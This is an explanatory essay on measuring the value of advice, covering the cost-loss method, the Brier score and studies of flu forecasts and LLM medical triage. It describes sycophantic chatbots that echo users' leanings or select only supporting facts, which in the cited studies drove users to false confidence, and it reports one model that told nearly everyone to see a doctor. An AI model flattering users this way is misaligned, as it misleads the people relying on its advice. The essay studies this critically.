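Most pairs of advisers can't be ranked like this. A cautious adviser might say "expand" to only half of the owners whose branches would succeed, but to just 5% of the others. It is right 77% of the time, and following it yields $10,500, so the 80% adviser is better. But if a failed branch cost $150,000 instead of $50,000, the 80% adviser would be worth only $1,200 and the cautious one $7,500. With two states, as Blackwell's 1953 paper points out, the comparison depends on the rates of two kinds of error, which here are encouraging a bad branch and discouraging a good one. Each of these advisers makes one error less often and the other more often, so the choice between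 them depends on what each error costs and can't be made from a single accuracy score.

### Why pure agreement carries no information

An adviser that always agrees is the extreme case. Call the owner's leaning $\ell$. If the message depends only on her leaning, then $P(m \mid s, \ell) = P(m \mid \ell)$, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(s \mid m, \ell) = \frac{P(m \mid s, \ell)\,P(s \mid \ell)}{P(m \mid \ell)} = P(s \mid \ell)$$

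The message doesn't change her probabilities because she already knows her leaning. The same action is still best, so the value of the advice is zero.

The assistant's eloquence makes no difference. The proof fails, however, if anything else about the case affects the message. For example, the more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's trial still raised some facts and some opposing arguments, so it was not a pure agreer.

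The value of zero also depends on the owner knowing that the assistant always agrees with her. Suppose an owner leans towards expanding but, having done the sums, would stay. She asks this assistant, mistaking it for the 80% adviser. When it says "expand", she raises her estimated probability of success from 40% to 73%, expects to make $30,000 and goes ahead. Her true expected result is still −$6,000, so the advice costs her $6,000 on average.

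*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a closely related mistake, in which a user tells a chatbot her hypothesis, the chatbot makes up examples that fit it, and she treats them as fresh evidence about the world. Each user grows surer of the hypothesis she suggested, although the average belief across many users doesn't change. This happens even to careful, unbiased users if they are wrong about where the examples come from.

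They then tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them new sequences. Of those who got random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who got the chatbot's default output. The default chatbot did no better than one told to confirm the person's guess, where 8.4% found the rule. It also raised people's confidence about as much as an openly sycophantic one.

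More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, but hardly enough to explain a fivefold gap. The larger limitation is that the puzzle favors the theory, because a guess such as "even numbers going up by two" is a narrower version of the true rule, so examples that fit the guess can never refute it. By contrast, a café owner who is wrong about the local market will at least sometimes see facts that contradict their beliefs.

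An assistant can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial chatbot shows her one at random. A sycophantic chatbot shows her one that supports her opinion, if either does. When her opinion is false, the impartial chatbot gives her a supporting fact 40% of the time. The sycophantic one does so 64% of the time, because it fails only if both facts point toward the truth. A user who assumes the fact was chosen at random will take it as evidence that she is right.

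The simulated users reasoned perfectly, but a sycophantic chatbot could still lead them to 99% confidence in a false belief. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less likely, as did telling users that it might be sycophantic, but neither measure prevented it.

This is consistent with the rule that advice can't hurt someone who uses it correctly. The rule concerns the average over all the chatbots the user thinks she might be talking to, so she can still do badly with the one she has.

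### Choices that change the answer

The choice of baseline matters most in the café example, where it changes the value of the 80% adviser from $13,200 to $19,200. Guo et al. and Amin et al. also use a baseline that assumes people make the best possible use of their own information, and measure how much the advice adds to that.

The café owners' leanings contain no information, since they all lean the same way. Suppose instead that each owner had a hunch that was right 70% of the time in both states. Acting on the hunch would yield $7,800. Following the 80% adviser would still yield $13,200. If the hunch and the adviser make their mistakes independently, combining them yields no more, because the owner should follow the adviser whenever the two disagree. The adviser now adds only $5,400, although it is as accurate as before.

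What a person knows can also make advice more valuable. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them is available, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment, so either one alone might be worth almost nothing. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%, high enough that having both might be worth a great deal.

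I think an evaluation should usually report at least two of these figures. When deciding whether to give people the assistant at all, the right comparison is with what they would have done without it. But if most of the gain disappears when the assistant is compared with the best uninformed choice, the leaflet is probably the better buy.

The value of advice also depends on the owner's attitude to risk. The calculations so far assume that losing $50,000 is exactly as bad as gaining $50,000 is good. Suppose instead that an owner has $100,000 in savings, and that halving her wealth would hurt her as much as doubling it would please her, which economists call logarithmic utility. The most she should pay for perfect information is then about $20,100, compared with $24,000 for an owner who cares only about the average outcome. For the 80% adviser, the figure falls much further, from $13,200 to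 about $6,500, because an owner who follows its advice to expand still has a 27% chance of losing half her savings.

Caution can also make advice more valuable. If 60% of branches succeeded, both owners would expand without advice. Perfect information would then be worth $20,000 to the owner who cares only about the average and about $31,000 to the cautious one, who would pay extra to avoid a failed expansion. In *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013) proved that more risk-averse people value perfect information about an investment more if they would accept the investment without it, and less if they would reject it. An earlier technical note, *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, found a similar result for a class of projects that don't make money on average. No risk-averse person would pay more for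 perfect information about these projects than a risk-neutral person would.

The sums above count only the owner's money. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that this can badly misstate what information is worth to everyone together. In *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (1967), he imagined a community in which everyone owns the same claims to corn under two possible future harvests. Someone who secretly learns which harvest is coming can sell the claims that will be worthless and buy ones that will pay. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and they all end up with the corn they would have had anyway, so information that is worth a lot to one person can be worth nothing to the community. Public information does have value to the community when people can also choose what to produce, because they can put their resources where they will pay off. Hirshleifer published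 the argument as *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971).

Most advice probably falls between these cases. Suppose $40,000 of the $60,000 that a successful branch earns comes from customers who leave the café next door. Compared with never expanding, following the 80% adviser gains each owner $13,200 on average but costs the café next door $12,800, for a combined gain of $400. But compared with what the owners would have done without the advice, the café next door gains $3,200, because fewer owners open a branch that takes its customers.

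## The cost-loss method for act-or-wait decisions

The café owners had to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. Many of the questions people bring to an assistant involve a simpler choice between paying a known cost now for protection and saving the money but risking a bigger loss. Someone with a fever, for example, can see a doctor today or wait. Meteorologists have worked on decisions like this for about a century, because most people who use a frost or ice warning face one.

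### When to protect

Suppose a plant nursery owner will lose $50 worth of seedlings if she leaves them uncovered on a night with frost. Covering them costs $10 in labor and prevents the whole loss.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the seedlings | $10 | $10 |
| Leave them uncovered | $50 | $0 |

Covering the seedlings costs $10 whatever the weather. Leaving them uncovered costs, on average, $50 times the probability of frost. She should cover them whenever that probability is above 10/50, or 20%. The general rule is to act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Richardson derives this rule in the same way in *Predictability and economic value*. If protection is cheap compared with the loss, even a small chance of frost justifies acting.

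The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström described the value of weather warnings in these terms in 1922. In 1977 the American meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how much several kinds of forecast, from a plain yes or no to a probability, are worth to someone in this position. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, applied the method to forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting points and uses the share of runs that produce frost as the probability of frost.

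Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happens) and value (people gain by using it). We can judge an assistant on all three. If it tells a neutral questioner that a symptom has a 30% chance of being serious, but tells a user who is hoping for good news not to worry, it lacks consistency. Much sycophancy is probably inconsistency of this kind. Tests with an answer key measure quality. Neither consistency nor quality guarantees value, because forecasts become valuable only by influencing what people decide. Murphy wrote that they "possess no intrinsic value" (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*).

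### Relative value

The nursery has frost on 20% of nights (the base rate). A local weather service warns the owner of 80% of the frosts (the hit rate) and wrongly warns her on 10% of the frost-free nights (the false alarm rate). Over 1,000 nights, she gets 160 correct warnings, 80 false alarms, and 40 frosts without a warning. If she covers her seedlings on exactly the nights she is warned, she spends $2,400 on labor and loses $2,000 in seedlings, an average of $4.40 a night.

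Without a forecast, her best option is to cover the seedlings every night or never, and both happen to cost her $10 a night. With a perfect forecast, she would cover them only on the 200 frosty nights, and her average cost over all nights would be $2. So the warnings save her $5.60 a night out of the $8 that perfect forecasts would save, and their relative value is 5.60/8, or 0.7.

Two neighbors get the same frosts and the same warnings, and each would lose $50 if a frost hit her unprotected plants. To protect them, one has to hire heaters for $25 a night. The other only has to close some vents, which costs her $2.50 in slower growth.

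| Cost of protecting | Cost-loss ratio | Nightly cost of the best policy without a forecast | Nightly cost if she follows the warnings | Nightly cost with perfect forecasts | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 0.05 | $2.50 (always protect) | $2.60 | $0.50 | −0.05 |
| $10 | 0.2 | $10 (always or never) | $4.40 | $2 | 0.7 |
| $25 | 0.5 | $10 (never protect) | $8 | $5 | 0.4 |

The neighbor with the vents would do better to ignore the weather service. Closing the vents costs her so little that she should do it every night, but if she relies on the warnings, she leaves the vents open during 40 frosts. The same warnings help two growers and harm the third, so meteorologists report value as a curve, plotting relative value against the cost-loss ratio.

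The curve is above zero for anyone who should act after a warning and do nothing without one. The chance of frost is 160/240, or 67%, after a warning and 40/760, or 5.3%, without one, so the warnings help growers with cost-loss ratios between 0.053 and 0.67. A grower with a lower ratio should protect her crop every night, and one with a higher ratio shouldn't protect it even after a warning. Richardson's curve for a real forecast, ECMWF's single best guess about rain five days ahead, has a similar shape. Users with ratios around 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none.

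In symbols, relative value is

$$V = \frac{\min(\alpha, s) - \alpha\,[Hs + F(1-s)] - s(1-H)}{\min(\alpha, s) - \alpha s}$$

where $\alpha$ is the cost-loss ratio, $s$ the base rate, $H$ the hit rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. All costs are in units of the loss, so $\min(\alpha, s)$ is the cost of the best policy without a forecast, and $\alpha s$ is the cost with perfect forecasts. The first part of the numerator after $\min(\alpha, s)$ is what the user spends on protection, and the last part is what she loses to events that arrive without a warning. The calculation is a special case of the value of information, divided by the value of perfect information, except that the result can be negative because it assumes the user follows every warning.

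### Why the peak equals hit rate minus false alarm rate

The curve peaks where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. The owner with the $10 covers is at this point. Without a forecast, she has no reason to prefer covering every night to never covering, so she has the most to gain from a forecast.

Compared with someone who never covers, she saves $40 on each frost she catches and loses $10 on each false alarm, but frost-free nights are four times as common as frosty ones. A percentage point on either the hit rate or the false alarm rate is therefore worth 8 cents a night. Her saving is $8 × (0.8 − 0.1) a night, and perfect forecasts would save her $8, so the relative value is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The relative value equals $H - F$ at any base rate $s$ when $\alpha = s$, because the numerator of the formula becomes $s(1-s)(H-F)$ and the denominator becomes $s(1-s)$.

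This gives a quick test for an adviser that only echoes people. Suppose an assistant tells each grower to do whatever she is already leaning toward, and the leanings have nothing to do with the weather. A grower who feels like covering her plants on 60% of nights will hear "cover them" before 60% of the frosts and 60% of the frost-free nights. The hit rate and the false alarm rate are equal, so the peak value is zero. An ECMWF newsletter article makes the same point about random forecasts and forecasts that never change. At other cost-loss ratios, following the echo is worse than choosing the best fixed policy without an adviser. The grower with the heaters would spend $19 a night instead of $10, though she would also have spent $19 if she had acted on her leanings without the assistant.

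In practice, people's leanings usually contain some information. People who feel worse are more inclined to see a doctor, and more of them need one. An assistant that echoes people's leanings will therefore have a higher hit rate than false alarm rate, and could score, say, 0.3 without contributing anything. Evaluators should also measure the hit rate and false alarm rate of people's choices without the assistant, and see how much the assistant improves on them.

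### Why probabilities serve more people

A yes-or-no warning has a threshold built into it, and the forecaster chose that threshold without knowing what protection costs each user. If the forecaster gives a probability instead, each user can compare it with her own cost-loss ratio. Suppose the weather service in the example starts to publish the probabilities behind its warnings:

| Stated chance of frost | Nights in 1,000 | Frosts on those nights |
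|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 |
| 10% | 360 | 36 |
| 50% | 140 | 70 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 |

These probabilities are calibrated, since frost occurs as often as each one states. The old warnings covered the nights at 50% and above, so the owner with the $10 covers does what she did before. But the neighbor with the vents can now leave them open only on the 1% nights. She spends $1.70 a night, and the relative value for her rises from −0.05 to 0.4. For a grower whose protection costs $40, following the old warnings would have had a relative value of −0.8, while acting only at 90% has a relative value of 0.25.

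Forecasters have found the same thing with real weather. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), compares one run of a detailed weather model with 14 runs of a coarser one that together needed about as much computing. For forecasts three or more days ahead, users at every cost-loss ratio did better with the 14 coarse runs, because these gave them a probability. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) turned an AI model that made single forecasts into one that gives a range of them. For unusually high or low temperatures, winds and pressures ten days ahead, the single forecast had a peak relative value of 0.07, compared with 0.32 for the range.

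The gain from the forecasts depends on their calibration. If the service overstated the risk, calling the 1% nights 10% and the 10% nights 30%, the neighbor with the vents would close them every night and gain nothing from the forecasts. This is easy to correct if someone has kept records. As Richardson explains, users can relabel the probabilities, reading "10%" as 1% if frost followed 1% of those forecasts.

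A published value curve for probabilities usually shows the value each user could get by acting at her own best threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies the method to icy roads and states that its curve shows this potential value, not the value realized at any threshold fixed in advance. A council that grits its roads at a threshold borrowed from another council may get much less value.

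### What the Brier score averages

Value curves often cross, and then neither adviser is better for everyone. Summarizing each adviser's value in a single number requires choosing how much weight to give each cost-loss ratio. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, has an implicit set of weights. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

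If users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all users receive the same probability $p$, those with a ratio below $p$ take protective action.

- If nothing happens, all of that spending was avoidable. Averaged over all users it comes to $p^2/2$, in units of the loss.
- If the event happens, the people with ratios above $p$ suffer a loss that they could have prevented at a cost of $\alpha$. The avoidable part, averaged over all users, is $(1-p)^2/2$.

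In both cases the avoidable expense is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the avoidable expense of this imaginary population. The nursery forecasts have a Brier score of 0.080, while someone who stated the base rate of 20% every night would score 0.160. The forecasts therefore remove half of the avoidable expense, which meteorologists call a Brier skill score of 0.5. Palmer and Richardson trace the result to a 1966 paper by Murphy.

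An adviser that always gave the true probability would be the best choice for every user. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes this point about deciding when to pay for a review of work that may be faulty. Real advisers fall short of this, and their errors may not show at one cost-loss ratio but raise the user's costs at another. In the paper's simulation, four ways of combining several probabilities into one did equally well at a ratio of 0.5. At 0.2, some led to higher costs than necessary, such as 0.182 when the minimum was 0.165.

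Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread evenly either. Richardson lists estimates from earlier research: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. These are all low, and the Brier score gives users with low ratios little weight. ECMWF's forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on only 2% of occasions, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but users with ratios near the base rate got about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

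One remedy is to average only over ratios that users plausibly have, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) develops a version of the Brier score that does this. Medical researchers who test prediction models use a similar tool, the decision curve, which shows a model's net benefit at each threshold probability at which a doctor might treat. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), the model with the highest net benefit at a given threshold always has the lowest loss at that threshold on the corresponding Brier curve.

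A developer who has one kind of user in mind can score that user's decisions directly instead of using the averages. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, did this for a conventional weather model and an AI one, using simulated decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power. Which model did better sometimes changed even between decisions that looked similar, and standard accuracy scores did not reliably predict it.

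### Flu forecasts

A health agency can pay for extra vaccination before a flu season or risk being unprepared for a severe one. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) applied the method to this choice in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*. They took forecasts from FluSight, a contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and called a season severe if flu-like illness accounted for more than 6.6% of outpatient visits at its peak. Their Value Score is the relative value of acting on a model's forecast at the start of the season, compared with acting on the historical share of severe seasons, which they put at 32%.

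The Value Scores bore little relation to the contest's own ranking, which used a form of log score, a measure of how much probability a model gave to what happened. CU-BMA had the highest average Value Score, 0.47, but had come second to last on the log score. Delphi-Density2, which had come first on the log score, had an average Value Score of −0.10. Its average was low because it did much worse than the historical figure at low cost-loss ratios, although it did better than that figure at some higher ones.

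Part of the explanation is that the log score treats guessing too high and guessing too low as equally bad, but the two errors cost an agency different amounts. If one model leads it to prepare and another doesn't, it pays for preparation with the first and risks the full loss with the second. When preparing is cheap compared with the loss, guessing too high is the less expensive mistake.

However, Gerlee and colleagues had only seven seasons of data, and just one of those seasons was severe. CU-BMA gave that season a 54.5% chance of being severe and gave none of the others more than 38.5%. An agency with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 would have prepared only for the severe season and earned a perfect score of 1. An agency with a ratio of 0.05 that never prepared would have scored about −2.2, entirely because of that one season. Another severe season could easily reorder the models, so the study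 is weak evidence about which model to use, though it is good evidence that the choice of score matters.

### "See a doctor or wait"

To apply the method to an assistant, an evaluator needs cases in which someone has established what the person should have done. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, used 45 descriptions of symptoms that real people had posted online. Two physicians judged that 32 of the people needed medical care and that 13 could look after themselves. Each of 22 ChatGPT models assessed every case ten times. From the published results for the choice between medical care and self-care, we can work out the value curves:

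| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Peak value | Cost-loss ratios at which the advice helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 86% | 51% | 0.35 | 0.41 to 0.81 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 98% | 74% | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 100% | 99% | 0.01 | Hardly any |

GPT-5.2 never missed anyone who needed care, but it told nearly everyone to get it, so its advice carried almost no information. Of the 22 models, o4-mini-high has the highest peak, but at a ratio of 0.71, which describes someone for whom a visit to the doctor is nearly as bad as the harm it might prevent. For a person with a ratio of 0.3, GPT-5's advice has a relative value of about 0.15, and o4-mini-high's has a relative value of about −0.31. When o4-mini-high recommended self-care, the person still had a 41% chance of needing a doctor.

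These models are no longer current, and 13 self-care cases are too few to measure a false alarm rate well. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 urological cases. The models had hit rates of 93–100% and false alarm rates of 0–4% when judging whether a patient should go to an emergency department immediately, which gives peak values between 0.93 and 1. They were worse at telling patients who could stay at home from those who should see a doctor at some point, and recognized 52–88% of the patients who could safely stay at home.

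Cai and colleagues made half of their cases emergencies, surely a far higher share than among people who ask a chatbot about a symptom. An evaluator can take the hit rate and false alarm rate from a test like this, but should take the base rate from real users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest hit rate of the six, 93.3%, and no false alarms. About 6% of the test patients it did not send to the emergency department should have gone. If only 5% of the people who asked had an emergency, that figure would be about 0.35%, low enough to reassure many more of them.

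Even the hit rate varies with the kind of emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's health assistant recognized classic emergencies, such as a stroke, in all 128 attempts. It missed the emergency in 33 of 64 attempts where the danger was still developing, and nearly all of those misses involved a worsening asthma attack.

The evaluator also needs cost-loss ratios. A visit to the doctor may cost a fee and half a day's pay. Few people can put a price on a missed infection, but Richardson points out that they don't have to, because we can ask a person how likely a serious problem would have to be before she would go. If she would go at 1 in 10 but not at 1 in 20, her ratio is between 0.05 and 0.1, and it already reflects any reluctance to take risks. If money figures are available, the loss should include only what the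 visit can prevent. Suppose a visit costs $100 and the untreated illness would cost $1,000, of which prompt treatment saves $800. The ratio is 100/800, or 0.125, rather than 100/1,000, or 0.1.

The assistant could also use the ratio. It could state a probability and let the user decide, or ask how hard it would be for her to see someone before recommending anything. A different prompt can change the threshold in its advice. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, models given a standard prompt recognized only 13% of the cases suitable for self-care. A prompt based on how people reason in real situations raised this to 30%, and the models still recognized 98% of the emergencies, although the test included only two emergency cases.

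### Where the method stops working

The two-by-two table allows only two actions, but someone with a fever can also phone a nurse, ask a pharmacist or make an appointment for a later day. The method can handle more actions, and Raeth and Ludwig's wind-power producer chose among 11. With more than two actions, however, no single ratio describes the user, and there is no simple curve to draw.

The cost-loss method also requires someone to know the costs. Raeth and Ludwig could not find any weather-dependent decision for which somebody had written down the full costs, so they had to invent plausible ones. Gerlee and colleagues had no estimate of the cost-loss ratio for flu, so they averaged over nearly the whole range of possible ratios. A curve across ratios shows how much this uncertainty matters. If one assistant is better at every ratio a user might plausibly have, nobody needs to know the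 user's exact ratio to choose between the assistants.

A harder problem for personal advice is that the method treats each decision as a one-off. "Wait" in the table means never taking protection, but a sensible person who waits will reconsider tomorrow. Suppose seeing a doctor costs 10, an untreated serious illness costs 50, and the chance of one is 30%. Under the rule, the person should go, because going costs 10 and staying at home costs 15 on average. But if a serious illness would become apparent by tomorrow, and a day's delay would add only 10 to the harm, waiting a day and going only if symptoms worsen costs 0.3 × (10 + 10) = 6 on average. An evaluation that scored "wait and see how you feel in the morning" as "don't go" would therefore undervalue good advice.

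All these calculations assume that people always follow the adviser's recommendations. If the nursery owner covers her seedlings on only half of the warnings, chosen at random, the relative value drops from 0.7 to 0.35, even though the forecasts are as good as before. She may well start ignoring warnings after enough false alarms.

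## Separating the information in advice from the use people make of it

Suppose some café owners ignore the adviser that is right 80% of the time. Everyone it tells to expand does so, but half of those it tells not to expand open a branch anyway. Only 14% of the branches opened against its advice succeed, so those owners lose an average of about $34,300 each. The average payoff across all owners falls from $13,200 to $3,600.

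The more agreeable adviser, which replaced a random half of its verdicts with "expand", also yielded $3,600, from owners who did whatever it recommended. The two cases match on everything that happens after the advice:

| Share of all owners | Agreeable adviser, owners always follow it | 80% adviser, half of owners ignore "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Heard "expand" | 72% | 44% |
| Expanded | 72% | 72% |
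| Expanded and succeeded | 36% | 36% |
| Expanded and failed | 36% | 36% |

A developer who sees only the last three rows can't tell bad advice from ignored advice, and the two need different fixes. Undoing the agreeable training would fix the bad advice. If owners are ignoring the advice, helping them make better use of the existing verdicts would do more than making the verdicts more accurate. Even if the adviser never made a mistake, the average payoff would be only $9,000 as long as half the owners ignored "stay".

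Potential value is what advice would be worth if people used it in the best possible way, and realized value is what it is worth given how they do use it. The baseline for both is the best uninformed choice. The agreeable adviser's potential and realized values are both $3,600. The 80% adviser has a potential value of $13,200, but these owners realize only $3,600 of it.

### What to record

To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator needs a record of each message as well as each action. A record of the owner's beliefs also helps, because it can show why she ignored the message. Expanding makes money on average if the chance of success is above about 45%. Suppose one owner hears "stay" but still puts her chance at 60% because she doesn't trust the adviser. Seeing its track record might change her mind. Another owner accepts that her chance is only 14% and expands anyway. Perhaps she wants a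 café near her daughter's school and would accept a loss to have one. Her decision may be right for her, and the financial figures would then overstate her loss.

An owner may also ignore advice because she knows something the adviser doesn't, for example that her main competitor is about to close. If the owners who expanded against the advice succeeded 60% of the time instead of 14%, they were right to ignore it. The evaluator should ask for the owner's estimate both before and after the advice, because a final estimate of 60% shows that she listened if it fell from 90%, but suggests that she didn't if it was 60% all along.

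### Measuring the information people leave unused

The framework of Guo and colleagues measures how much of the available information people fail to use in their decisions. It starts from two payoffs. The no-information baseline is the payoff from the best uninformed choice, which is zero for the café owners. The rational benchmark is the payoff from the best possible use of all the available information, here $13,200.

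Guo and colleagues then treat people's final decisions as a signal. An analyst who sees only what each owner decided uses that to make the best choice she can. When half the owners ignore "stay", she can do no better than copy them, which earns $3,600. If she could also see the adviser's messages, she would earn $13,200. The $9,600 difference is the value of the information that was in the messages but didn't reach the decisions. With the agreeable adviser, seeing the messages would add nothing because the owners already did what they recommended, so the adviser itself has to improve.

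The analyst also needs the actual payoffs, because decisions can contain information that people use badly. Owners who did the opposite of every verdict would lose $19,200 on average, yet their decisions would contain all the information in the verdicts, since anyone could recover the verdicts by reversing the decisions.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to deepfakes, which are videos faked with AI. In an earlier experiment, 5,524 people had judged whether videos were genuine, with and without an AI's prediction. Guo and colleagues scored the judgments with the Brier score. They set the maximum information value at what someone could achieve by combining the AI's predictions, the people's judgments and seven visible features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of this maximum, and people's unaided judgments contained about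 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

The AI helped, but anyone who had copied its predictions would have kept the full 65%. People lost more than half of the AI's information when they combined it with their own impressions. The ceiling is probably too low, because seven features can't describe everything in a video, but a higher ceiling would shrink all three percentages by the same proportion. The method also shows what information people and the AI each missed. For example, people could have gained more than the AI by paying attention to flickering faces.

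One AI can be more accurate than another but add less to what people know. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The two AIs in the experiment had nearly the same accuracy, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. If participants had used the advice perfectly, this AI would have reduced their errors by about 2.6 percentage points more than the other, but in practice the difference was only 0.3 points.

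A better explanation recovered some of the lost value. With no explanation, the AI with the extra information reduced people's errors by 6.0 points, and a standard explanation of how each feature affected its estimate made no difference. When the display also highlighted the features that gave the AI information people had missed, the reduction rose to 6.9 points. Guo and colleagues deliberately built the information gap into this experiment, so the result shows that such explanations can work, but not how much they would help elsewhere.

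### Where medical advice gets lost

The deepfake detector received the whole video, but a chatbot receives only what its user types. Information can therefore be lost before the chatbot answers as well as after.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both losses. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine the problems were their own. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants then chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

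When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, even in the best of the three groups. They chose the right action about as often as people without a chatbot, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. With 600 answers in each group, the trial could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points in the choice of action, but not one large enough to close the gap with good medical advice.

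In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of the chats, compared with 95% when they had the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 chats closely and found that the user's first message left out something important in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the models advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

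The second loss came after the models had answered. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, and 34% of these were relevant. In people's final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were relevant, so people were barely able to pick out the good suggestions.

These losses need different fixes. A model can reduce the first by asking questions, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a tidy test case and what patients say the "preformulation gap". It cites an older study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's account, and 66 of those diagnoses matched the final one. Tests that give the model a complete case don't measure whether it can get such an account from a patient. A model could probably reduce the second loss by offering fewer possibilities and saying clearly which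 action it recommends.

Developers may not find these faults by having another language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results didn't predict which cases real people would find difficult.

The trial has two main limitations. Participants read about symptoms instead of feeling them, and a person in pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The models are also old, because Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models do very well on some complete cases, such as the urological emergencies in the study by Cai and colleagues. But Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement in advice about seeking care across 22 ChatGPT models, and the most accurate, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Neither study tested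 people using the models. Bean and colleagues said it was unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it.

A larger and somewhat newer trial could help to answer this. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to the trial summary on Syfrah, it randomly assigned people to use either the Chinese language model DeepSeek or a search engine. The registry entry describes the design but gives no findings.

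People can also lose value by following advice too closely. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions. The researchers did not tell them that the model's answer or citations were wrong on some questions. The model raised accuracy overall but also led to false reliance. The average improvement hides this reliance, so an evaluator has to know which individual messages were wrong to detect it.

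### Warnings that people learn to ignore

Few people who use a forecast know its hit rate and false alarm rate, so most learn from experience whether it is worth following. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009) adds this learning to the cost-loss method by modelling users who learn by reinforcement, becoming more likely to repeat choices that have worked out well. These users get a lower relative value from forecasts than the standard calculation gives.

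The shortfall is greatest for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios, because those with very high or very low ratios have little to gain from forecasts. It is also greatest for forecasts of intermediate skill, because users lose nothing by distrusting a useless forecast and quickly learn to trust a nearly perfect one. The nursery owner's frost warnings are of intermediate skill. One in three is a false alarm, so she will often have a run of bad experiences with a service that would save her money in the long run.

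If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, a forecaster may do better to issue fewer. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out how many fewer, starting from Aesop's fable. They valued an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and the three sheep at risk at $600, which gives a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. By the standard rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. But then as many as 90% of his warnings could be false, and the villagers in the fable stopped responding when about two-thirds were false.

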